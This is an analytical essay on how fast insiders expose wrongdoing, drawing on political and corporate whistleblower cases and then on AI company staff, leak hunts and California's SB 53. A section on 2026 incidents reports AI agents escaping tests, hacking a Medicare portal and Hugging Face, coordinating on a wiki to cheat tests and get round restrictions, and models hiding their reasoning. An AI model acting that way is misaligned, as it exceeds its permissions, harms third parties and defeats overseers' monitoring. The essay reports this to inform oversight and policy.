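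Insiders came forward quickly once the attempt had failed. On 6 December Kwak said publicly that he had been ordered to drag members out of the chamber. The same day, the deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, told members that Yoon had ordered him to help arrest politicians. These accounts came three days too late to prevent the declaration, but in time to influence Yoon's removal. A first vote to impeach him failed on 7 December and a second succeeded a week later. Speaking had also become safer by 6 December, and anyone who had taken part had a reason to give his own version before prosecutors questioned him.

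Parliament could defeat Yoon without a whistleblower because he had to announce martial law for it to take effect, but someone who seized power covertly might never have to announce anything.

### Two disputes over Georgia's votes

After losing the 2020 election, President Trump tried to change the result in Georgia, which he had lost by about 12,000 votes. Congress was due to count the states' electoral votes on 6 January 2021, so everyone involved faced the same deadline. One part of the effort became public within a day, while another stayed secret until after Trump had left office.

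On 2 January Trump telephoned Brad Raffensperger, the Republican official in charge of Georgia's elections, and asked him to find 11,780 votes, just enough to win. Raffensperger's staff recorded the call. Trump tweeted his own version of the conversation the next morning, and The Washington Post published the recording later that day. Trump had also pressured Georgia's governor, attorney general and legislators (Brookings, 2022), so Raffensperger may have had some idea what to expect.

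Raffensperger skipped nearly every stage that delays an ordinary employee. Trump made the request to him directly, so he didn't have to work out what was happening. He didn't work for Trump and had no manager to raise it with first. He could also defeat the request by refusing it, so it's hard to say how much the recording changed. Everyone else did learn of the request from it, three days before the count.

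The other effort went through the Justice Department, where Jeffrey Clark ran the environmental division and, temporarily, the civil division. He had no part in the department's investigations of the election, which had found no fraud large enough to change the result. A disciplinary committee for Washington lawyers later heard evidence about what he did, and its findings in *In re Jeffrey B. Clark* (Phalen, 2024) give the times of some events to the minute.

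On 24 December, Trump asked Jeffrey Rosen, who had just become acting attorney general, whether he knew Clark. Rosen was puzzled because he did not think Trump and Clark had met. He asked Clark and learned that Clark had seen the president shortly before Christmas without telling his superiors. Department policy allowed only its most senior officials to deal with the White House. Clark was somewhat apologetic and promised it would not happen again.

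On 27 December, Trump spoke for about 90 minutes to Rosen and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, who took notes. When Rosen told Trump that the department could not change the outcome of the election, Trump replied, "Just say the election was corrupt and leave the rest to me". He added that people were telling him to put Clark in charge.

At 4:40 pm the next day, Clark emailed Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to Georgia's leaders for all three to sign. In it, he claimed the department had found significant concerns that might have affected the election in several states. He urged Georgia's legislature to meet and consider which electors Congress should accept. Donoghue replied at 5:50 pm that there was no chance he would sign it, and explained why its claims were false. Soon after 6 pm, he and Rosen were arguing with Clark in person.

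They also began to tell people who might have to act later. At 11:41 that night, Donoghue emailed Steven Engel, the official who would normally take over if Trump removed Rosen, and briefed Engel the next morning. Over lunch that day, Rosen told the White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, that Clark had been meeting the president, which Cipollone had not known.

The House January 6th Select Committee's *Resolution Recommending That the House of Representatives Find Jeffrey Bossert Clark* (2021) describes the last two days. On 2 January, the day of the Georgia call, Clark told Rosen that Trump had offered him Rosen's job, and that he might turn it down if Rosen sent the letters. Rosen refused. On 3 January, Clark said he would accept the job. According to PBS's *Senate report details Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election*, several officials told Trump in the Oval Office that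 day that they would resign if he appointed Clark. Cipollone called the letter a "murder-suicide pact". Trump dropped the plan, six days after Clark's email and three days before the count.

The New York Times made the plan public on 22 January, according to Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Letter to the Hon. Monty Wilkinson, Acting Attorney General*. That was 25 days after Clark's email and 16 days after the count. The report prompted the Senate Judiciary Committee to begin an eight-month investigation.

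Rosen and Donoghue were much better placed than most people who discover wrongdoing. Clark wanted their signatures on the letter, so they could block it unless Trump replaced Rosen. Their threat to resign probably worked partly as a threat to go public, since reporters would have asked why the department's leaders had all resigned three days before the count. It was still risky, because if Trump had appointed Clark anyway, Rosen and Donoghue would have had less than three days to explain the matter to people who knew nothing about it.

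The case also shows that an employee who found a letter like Clark's could not count on an outsider to see at once what was wrong with it, because people can judge the same documents very differently. The majority on the Senate Judiciary Committee thought the country had been half a step from a constitutional crisis. The Republican minority staff's *In Their Own Words* (2021) concluded from the same officials' testimony that Trump had not used the department to overturn the election. The disciplinary committee accepted that Clark sincerely believed the letter was appropriate, but found him extraordinarily reckless and recommended suspending him for two years. In July 2025 its parent board recommended disbarring him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Jeffrey Clark Faces Disbarment Over 2020 Election* (2025). The Justice Department sued to stop the disciplinary case in May 2026, according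 to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Sues DC Over Discipline of Trump Ally for Election Role* (2026).

Some of the dates are uncertain even in these cases. Rosen remembered first questioning Clark about the president on 26 December, while Donoghue's testimony suggests it was the 27th or 28th. Their accounts differ although both were lawyers testifying about a memorable fortnight and Donoghue had kept notes.

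### Several weeks: the call to Ukraine

On 25 July 2019, Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The White House announced that he had called to congratulate Zelensky on his election (Fortune, 2019). People inside the government heard that Trump had pressed Zelensky for help in getting re-elected. Earlier that month, Trump had suspended hundreds of millions of dollars in military aid to Ukraine, according to Rappler.

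| Date in 2019 | Event | Days since the call |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Trump speaks to Zelensky | 0 |
| 12 August | An intelligence employee complains to the inspector general | 18 |
| 26 August | The inspector general finds the complaint credible | 32 |
| 2 September | Legal deadline for passing the complaint to Congress | 39 |
| 9 September | The inspector general tells a House committee that it exists | 46 |
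| 11 September | The White House releases the aid | 48 |
| 26 September | The committee publishes the complaint | 63 |

The employee had not listened to the call. The complaint, which Tri States Public Radio (2019) reproduced, drew on accounts from more than half a dozen officials. The employee had official access to the information, knew the subject well, and had hired a lawyer to deal with Congress. Tom Tripp of Washington State University thinks the time spent gathering facts may also have helped conceal the employee's identity.

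The complaint went to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who investigates wrongdoing in the intelligence agencies and can pass urgent matters to Congress. He is inside the government but outside an employee's usual chain of command, so he is somewhere between an internal and an external recipient. By law he had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible. The director of national intelligence then had seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If both had used all their time, the committees would have received it on 2 September.

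In his letter to the director, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) explained how he had met his 14-day deadline, using all 14 days. He did not ask for the records of the call because he expected long negotiations over them and thought he was very unlikely to get them in time. He relied on other information that supported the complaint. He found some signs of possible political bias in the employee, but they did not change his view because he had evidence from other sources. Once he had decided, he asked the White House to preserve its records and give him access to them.

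The acting director, Joseph Maguire, then consulted lawyers at the White House and the Justice Department and decided that he did not have to forward the complaint. His general counsel argued that the law covered intelligence activities under the director's supervision, and that the complaint was about someone outside the intelligence agencies. The House committee learned of the complaint only because the inspector general wrote to its chairman, Adam Schiff, on 9 September, according to CBS News' *What to know about the mysterious whistleblower complaint involving Trump*. Schiff made the complaint's existence public within days, and the committee published the text on 26 September, after the House began an impeachment inquiry.

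The employee took 18 days to file the complaint, and officials took another 28 to tell the committee about it. Congress had planned for an inspector general who disbelieved a complaint. The director would still have had to forward it, and the employee could have approached the committees directly. But the law had the inspector general send complaints to the director first, and he used that step to consult lawyers who worked for Trump, the subject of this one. Justice Department officials had also been discussing how to handle an earlier complaint made at the CIA, according to WGBH's *How the White House and the DOJ Learned About the Whistleblower* (2019). Trump's side therefore had some warning before Congress did.

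On 9 September it was probably not too late for the complaint to make a difference, because the White House was still withholding the aid. It released the money two days later. The timing suggests that the complaint had some effect, but the White House already knew about it, and other pressures may have mattered more. If Trump had needed only a month to get what he wanted, even the legal timetable would have been too slow.

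### Months: reporters and a senator

In the Georgia case, the outside report was made and published on the same day. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, took about nine months to complete her hand-over, although she had documents and a reporter who wanted them. She was in touch with the reporter, who worked at The Wall Street Journal, by late 2020. She stayed at Facebook until May 2021 and copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion, much of it about harm to users. The newspaper published its first articles in September 2021, and she testified to a Senate committee in October.

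Much of that time probably went into making the story stronger and safer to publish. Haugen was still collecting material for the first few months, and the reporters had to understand it, check it and ask the company to respond. A nine-month delay was acceptable because the company would still be operating the following year. A witness to a plot only weeks from being carried out could not have waited that long, even if she had decided to report it immediately.

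Going to a legislator can be slower still. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, had worked on the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, later known as the Pentagon Papers. He began copying it in October 1969 and the next month started giving parts of it to William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright opposed the war but did not make the papers public. In March 1971, about 16 months after first going to Fulbright, Ellsberg turned to a reporter at The New York Times, which began publishing about three months later, on 13 June. A court stopped the Times from publishing for two weeks before the Supreme Court allowed it to resume.

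### Years: the Tuskegee study

Peter Buxtun took even longer to get a story out, though he recognised the wrongdoing almost immediately. In 1966 he was tracing cases of venereal disease for the US Public Health Service in San Francisco when he overheard a colleague talking about a man with syphilis in Alabama. Health officials were upset that a doctor had given the man penicillin, because the man was in a study of untreated syphilis. The next day Buxtun telephoned the agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and asked for everything it had on the study. An official sent him ten reports, as he recalled in The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller*.

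The researchers had followed nearly 400 infected black men, many of them sharecroppers, and had told them only that they had "bad blood". Doctors had been able to cure syphilis easily since 1943. Buxtun went to a library to read about the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors, then wrote a report comparing the study with their experiments. His boss expected the agency to fire Buxtun and asked him not to mention the boss's name when it did.

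Buxtun wrote to the head of the venereal disease section in November 1966. In March 1967, officials summoned him to Atlanta, where one of them berated him and insisted that the men were volunteers. Buxtun responded by reading from a report in which that official had acknowledged that the men would not have taken part without help with burial costs. He wrote again in November 1968, warning that the study was "political dynamite". The section head convened a panel of outside experts the following spring, but they decided not to stop the study.

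By the early 1970s, Buxtun had left for law school and was telling journalists about Tuskegee. One of them asked for a break from the news. Buxtun had known Edith Lederer of the Associated Press since 1968 (Breed, 2022, *Tuskegee syphilis exposé at 50*). In 1972 he finally persuaded her to look at the documents, and she was horrified. She thought the story needed a more experienced reporter, so she took it to her colleague Jean Heller at that summer's Democratic convention.

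The Public Health Service refused to talk to Heller. She went to a library and found an obscure medical journal that had been reporting on the study for years, and when she confronted officials with it, they gave in. The Associated Press published her story on 25 July 1972, a few weeks after she received the envelope. The study ended nearly four months later, by which time at least seven men had died of syphilis as a direct result of it.

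More than five and a half years had passed since Buxtun's first letter. He had first written to people who would not listen, then looked, on and off, for others who might. He had held documents from the start and had known a reporter for four years. Doctors could read about the study in medical journals, so the information was not secret. A few had objected, including physicians at two universities and another employee of the Public Health Service, but Buxtun did not know about them.

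### When the outsider does nothing

Some whistleblowers report to the right official without result. The University of Galway's *Case Studies* include Richard Bowen, who oversaw checks on mortgages that Citigroup bought from other lenders. In 2006 and 2007, he repeatedly warned senior executives that most of these mortgages broke the bank's own rules, even though Citigroup was guaranteeing to buyers that they met them. He lost his job in early 2008, then testified to the SEC for two days and gave it more than 1,000 pages of documents. He says that the investigators never contacted him again, and three months later the government had to rescue the bank.

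James Shelton joined Securency, a company owned by Australia's central bank, in 2007 and learned within months that colleagues were bribing foreign officials. He told a regulator, which made no difference, and the company dismissed him when he persisted. He then went to the press. The authorities brought their first charges in 2011.

A week after joining SunFirst, a small bank in Utah, Cathy Scharf noticed suspicious payments that turned out to be money laundering for gambling websites. The bank's president refused to let her report them. After attending a workshop on illegal internet gambling, she contacted the FBI, which told her to keep a journal and hire a lawyer. Her evidence led a regulator to set up an office inside the bank and freeze the accounts. Scharf stayed at the bank and kept passing information to the regulator, with help from two colleagues.

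Bowen had far more documents than most witnesses, so a lack of evidence alone cannot explain why his disclosure failed. His story and Shelton's rest mainly on their own accounts, and the regulators may have had reasons that neither man knew. But when a witness has little time, getting no reply from an official does as much harm as a refusal.

### What the fast cases have in common

The faster disclosures shared several features, but none of these features guaranteed speed.

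| Case | Recording or document | One flagrant act | Outside recipient already known | Allies | Visible deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia call | Recording | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 January |
| Clark's letter | Emails and notes | Yes | Not used | Yes | 6 January |
| Ukraine call | Accounts from officials | Yes | Inspector general | Yes | No |
| Challenger | Incomplete data | No | No | Yes | Launch time |
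| Tuskegee | Ten reports | No | A reporter, from 1968 | Few | No |

A recording helps mainly by reducing the recipient's work. Anyone who understood English could judge the Georgia call after listening for an hour, so the newspaper could check it quickly. Heller had to find a second source before officials would confirm the study, and Haugen's reporters had thousands of pages to read. Because a long document can take longer to check, a witness in a hurry would do better to hand over the two most important pages first and send the rest later.

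A single flagrant act also gives people something definite to react to. Donoghue could refuse Clark's letter in 70 minutes because it contained claims he knew were false and a space for his signature. At Tuskegee in 1966, the researchers were doing what they had done for 34 years, so Buxtun's superiors had no particular reason to reconsider the study that week rather than the next.

The Ukraine complainant had no deadline but had a lawyer and an official whose job was to receive such complaints. The Challenger engineers had a deadline, and several of them agreed about the danger, but they had nobody outside to call. Having a recipient arranged in advance may matter most, because a recipient is the hardest of these things to find at short notice, but five cases are far too few to test this.

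A deadline is also useful only if the witness knows it. Federal law fixed the date of the electoral count, and NASA had announced its launch date. People planning something covert can choose their own date and keep it secret, as Yoon did.

Because these cases are famous, they can't show how often people with the same advantages speak up. Suppose 1,000 employees each have a recording of their boss committing a crime, and ten of them pass it to a newspaper within a day. If all ten cases become famous, anyone who studies them will find a recording in every one, but won't know about the other 990 employees who also had one.

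## What staff at AI companies have done so far

Staff at AI companies have taken many concerns to reporters and legislators, a few within weeks. Most of the known cases concern unsafe products, poor testing or an employer's efforts to keep former staff quiet, and none involves a secret attempt to seize power. The table lists five cases with usable dates.

| Who, and about what | First signs | First report inside | First report outside |
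|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google's censored search engine | August 2018 | August 2018 | September 2018 |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief executive | By late 2022 | Autumn 2023 | None |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft's image generator | December 2023 | December 2023 | January 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI's exit agreements | April 2024 | No clear date | By May 2024 |
| Two employees, OpenAI's monitoring of its tests | Months before July 2026 | Months before July 2026 | By 29 September 2026 |

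### Named and anonymous whistleblowers

In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, published a review of 22 cases chosen from more than 70. Six of the cases name the whistleblower: Poulson, Jones, Kokotajlo, Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla and Frances Haugen of Facebook. All six first tried to raise the matter internally. Their cases lasted years, some for most of a decade, but that includes the lawsuits, inquiries and campaigns that followed. At least two of the six went outside the company much sooner.

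Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that it was secretly building for China, and then resigned. He had learned of it from a news story published on 1 August 2018, which relied on documents someone else had leaked. Google had kept Dragonfly secret since starting work on it in the spring of 2017, more than a year earlier, although a few hundred employees knew about it. Poulson's month therefore shows only how long one person took to act once the project was public.

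Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that the model behind the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He told Microsoft that month and wrote to members of Congress at the end of January. He had an advantage over most witnesses, because anyone with access to the product could check what he said.

In the sixteen remaining cases, insiders who stayed anonymous gave information to journalists, who published it between March 2025 and February 2026. Six of the cases concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Insiders revealed, for example, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described how the company's chatbot produced sexual images of children.

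AIWI concludes that anonymous reports now far outnumber named ones. Anonymous reports may also be quicker, but AIWI's examples do not include the date each source first knew of the problem. AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies to confirm it. It also found that all six named whistleblowers brought about some change at the company, though this may reflect which cases become well known more than the usual result of speaking up.

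### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. The terms also forbade signatories from mentioning that the agreement existed. According to an outside estimate in a post on the online forum LessWrong, cited by AIWI, the agreements bound more than 500 former employees.

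Departing staff recognised the problem immediately in this case, because OpenAI gave each of them the document. But those who signed had promised to keep it secret. Those thinking of refusing stood to lose a great deal of money and had no easy way to find out whether anyone else had refused.

Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, which included a promise not to criticise the company. He stood to lose about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote on LessWrong that he had given up the equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future. On 17 May the news site Vox published the agreement's terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, and on 23 May the company told former employees that it would not take their equity and was releasing them from the promise.

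OpenAI had used these agreements for about seven years, but gave them up within six days of the Vox article. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits the media coverage, because the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. But OpenAI had almost nothing to lose by no longer enforcing a promise, whereas people who had risked everything on a covert plan would have far more reason to hold out.

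### The board crisis of 2023

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board, which fired Altman on 17 November 2023. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent a long memo to only the independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he heard about them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* mentions a reported list of 20 occasions when Sutskever believed Altman had misled executives.

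Few witnesses could be better placed to act than Sutskever, a director who could vote on whether to fire the person he suspected. He still waited at least a year, and said he was waiting for a board that would listen. He also avoided Anna's mistake of telling someone who might alert the people under suspicion.

The board gave staff little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of 20 November, three days after the dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman was back in charge within five days of his dismissal.

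AI company staff can therefore organise quickly, but in this case they did so to support their chief executive. Most of them had not seen Sutskever's evidence, and many stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because they were about to sell shares at a high price. If a few directors removed a popular leader who was secretly plotting something, and did not explain why, staff might bring him back in the same way.

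During the inquiry that followed, employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Why open protest is easier

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Seven gave their names, and of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company.

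By July 2026, more staff at AI companies were willing to protest openly. That month, staff at several of these companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of the signatories.

That September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly that some researchers thought their work could wipe out humanity. A report on a hacking incident at OpenAI had alarmed him days earlier, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times. A gap of days is very short for a whistleblower, but Coxon was reacting to a published report and warning about a danger that people already debated in public.

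Someone who signs an open letter usually reveals nothing confidential, needs no evidence beyond what is public, and can see how many others have signed. If a company were willing to fire five people and picked them at random from 700 signers, each signer would have a less than 1% chance of being fired. If it instead fired the only five people who knew a leaked secret, the source would certainly be among them.

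Anna could not gather signatures without telling each colleague what she had found. If each colleague had a 5% chance of alerting the executives, she would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of keeping the secret after asking ten people, and about an 8% chance after asking 50.

Top AI researchers also have unusual bargaining power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising Axios's reporting, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to discuss the industry publicly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that companies would struggle if they fired a dozen such people at once, and that American labour law gives some protection to two or more employees who act together over working conditions.

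That power belongs mainly to researchers whom the company cannot easily replace. Ben, who manages contractors, and Chloe, who works in security, would have much less of it. A staff group could still give them someone to ask for advice before they had found any wrongdoing. Astral Codex Ten mentions one such group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which already supports interested employees.

### Incidents that became public late

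During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly broke out of OpenAI's tests and got into other organisations' computers. The public often learned of these incidents much later. The delay alone does not show that employees kept quiet, because perhaps nobody at the company knew for part of that time.

| Incident at OpenAI | Began | Someone inside knew | Became public | Time from knowledge to publication |
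|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models under test reach the internet | May | By 26 May | 26 August | 92 days |
| Agents take over a German wiki | May | Weeks or months before publication | 4 September | Weeks or months |
| Agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | About 24 September | About 43 days |

The Medicare incident has the clearest dates, because the Australian government released its emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into a website for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

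OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. Staff probably hadn't noticed it in the 54 days before that, so more courage to report wrongdoing would not have shortened this delay. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email for nearly 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

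OpenAI's message took more than a month to reach the top of the government, even though the company, unlike an employee, did not have to fear retaliation or find a lawyer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

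No published account mentions an employee who told the Australians during those 29 days. Anyone who knew may have assumed, correctly, that the company was about to tell them. Counting such a person as a silent witness to wrongdoing would be unfair, at least for the first week or two.

Insiders talked to the press about a small German wiki for programmers. AI agents had begun using it in May as a message board, where they exchanged advice on cheating in tests and getting round OpenAI's restrictions. They made more than 15,000 edits. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across this in late August and published a report on 4 September.

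Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet (Reuters story in NDTV, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company had reportedly known for months. Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

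As far as anyone knows, these people spoke only after Von Arx and Byrd had found the wiki themselves. Confirming a story takes less nerve than breaking one, because the reporter already has the facts and the source adds only that the company knew. The day after publication, OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

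The earliest warning came before the most serious incident, in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at OpenAI had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI said this publicly on 26 August and admitted that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

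The people who noticed in May may have seen it as a technical fault to repair and not thought of whistleblowing. Months before the breach, two other employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw the messages and spoke to the employees, whom it did not name. DT Next carries the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI said that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

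That story came out around 29 September, more than two months after the breach. The employees may have contacted the reporters much earlier, but judging by the known dates, their internal report failed and their outside report came too late to prevent the attack. They had warned of lax monitoring, and an outsider who heard only that in the spring might not have thought it urgent.

Companies can also report late because they don't know what their own systems are doing. According to DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. Two people quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* said OpenAI staff were slow to realise that the company's agents were behind an attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

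### Leak hunts and dismissals

In February 2026, according to AIWI, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to help find people who talk to outsiders. It had access to employees' internal messages, emails and documents, and the team used it to compare leaked news stories with that material and work out who could have known the details.

A few details can greatly narrow the search for a source. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and a story contains three facts, each from a document that 200 of them had opened. If people opened the documents independently, the expected number besides the source who had opened all three would be about 4,000 × 0.05^3, or 0.5. The source would have a 61% chance of being the only name on the list, and a 91% chance of sharing it with at most one other person. In practice, colleagues on the same team tend to read the same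 documents, so the list would be longer. If only a handful of people knew about a plot, the list would be short even before anyone checked who had opened the documents.

Dismissals also deter staff from reporting, though the reasons for them are often disputed. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

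In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation. Outsiders can't easily rule it out either, and the executive's coworkers had to guess whether she had been dismissed for objecting.

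The best-documented dismissals are those of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on 1 October 2026. All three wanted companies to keep AI models' written reasoning readable so that people could check the models' plans, and they had warned inside OpenAI about new designs that might make this harder. Balesni also discussed the matter with a board member and a senior executive.

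On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff called in three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff were looking for messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of the chats were set to delete themselves. A week later, the company summoned the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and fired them.

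OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They also said that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them. They did not reveal what information was involved.

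The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face breach. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and said "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

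Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company did not have a problem with the access itself.

Wiblin, who hosts an interview podcast, thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. That suspicion is reasonable, but the company could have had different evidence on each person. It also has a legitimate interest in hiding its designs from competitors. According to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites, some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. Nolan also quotes a lawyer who knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to a private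 safety group.

This does not make the three external whistleblowers. They say they reported their concerns inside the company and told outsiders nothing secret, and OpenAI accuses them of mishandling information, not of exposing wrongdoing. But their colleagues had to draw conclusions from the little they knew. Someone who discovered a plot by the executives would have seen that OpenAI could go from a news story to a round of dismissals in 30 days, less than half the 80 days Anna took to reach a regulator.

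On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They gave him until 13 November to answer, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, but some people were evidently still willing to talk to reporters. On 24 November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources for a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to control unreleased models, some of which had concealed their reasoning. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Each source was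 harder to trace because there were so many of them and because their worry was common among their colleagues. A witness who was one of only three people to know about a plot would be easier to identify.

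## Laws and reporting channels open to AI company staff

Laws and bills covering AI staff do much more to protect an employee who reports a plot than to get her report read quickly. Protection usually means that a court can restore her job or award her money after the company has punished her. For the report to be useful, someone with the power to act on it must also read it within days.

The table compares the main channels. The last column shows how each applies to a plan like the one in the invented case, which may not break any clear law.

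| Channel | Who may use it | For what | Deadline to respond | Would it cover the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, report to the authorities | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | None | Mainly if the company broke its own safety rules |
| SB 53, anonymous internal process | The same employees, at large companies | The same | Monthly updates | As above |
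| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of the law | None | Only if it broke a law, including SB 53 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a danger to the public or national security | None | Probably |
| EU AI Office reporting tool | People who learn of a breach through their work | A breach of the EU's AI Act | About three to six months, if it follows the Whistleblower Directive | Possibly |

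### Dangers that are not illegal

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal statutes generally protect private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that these statutes don't cover most warnings about AI safety. State laws mostly protect only people who report a breach of the law, although New York's goes further.

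Federal employees have broader protection than AI company staff. They can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and courts have not required them to wait until a catastrophe happens. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body about it. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee.

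### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

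Chloe, who works in security, would probably count as a covered employee. Anna might count too, depending on her duties as an engineer. Ben manages contractors, so he almost certainly would not be covered, and neither would the contractors.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

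- giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

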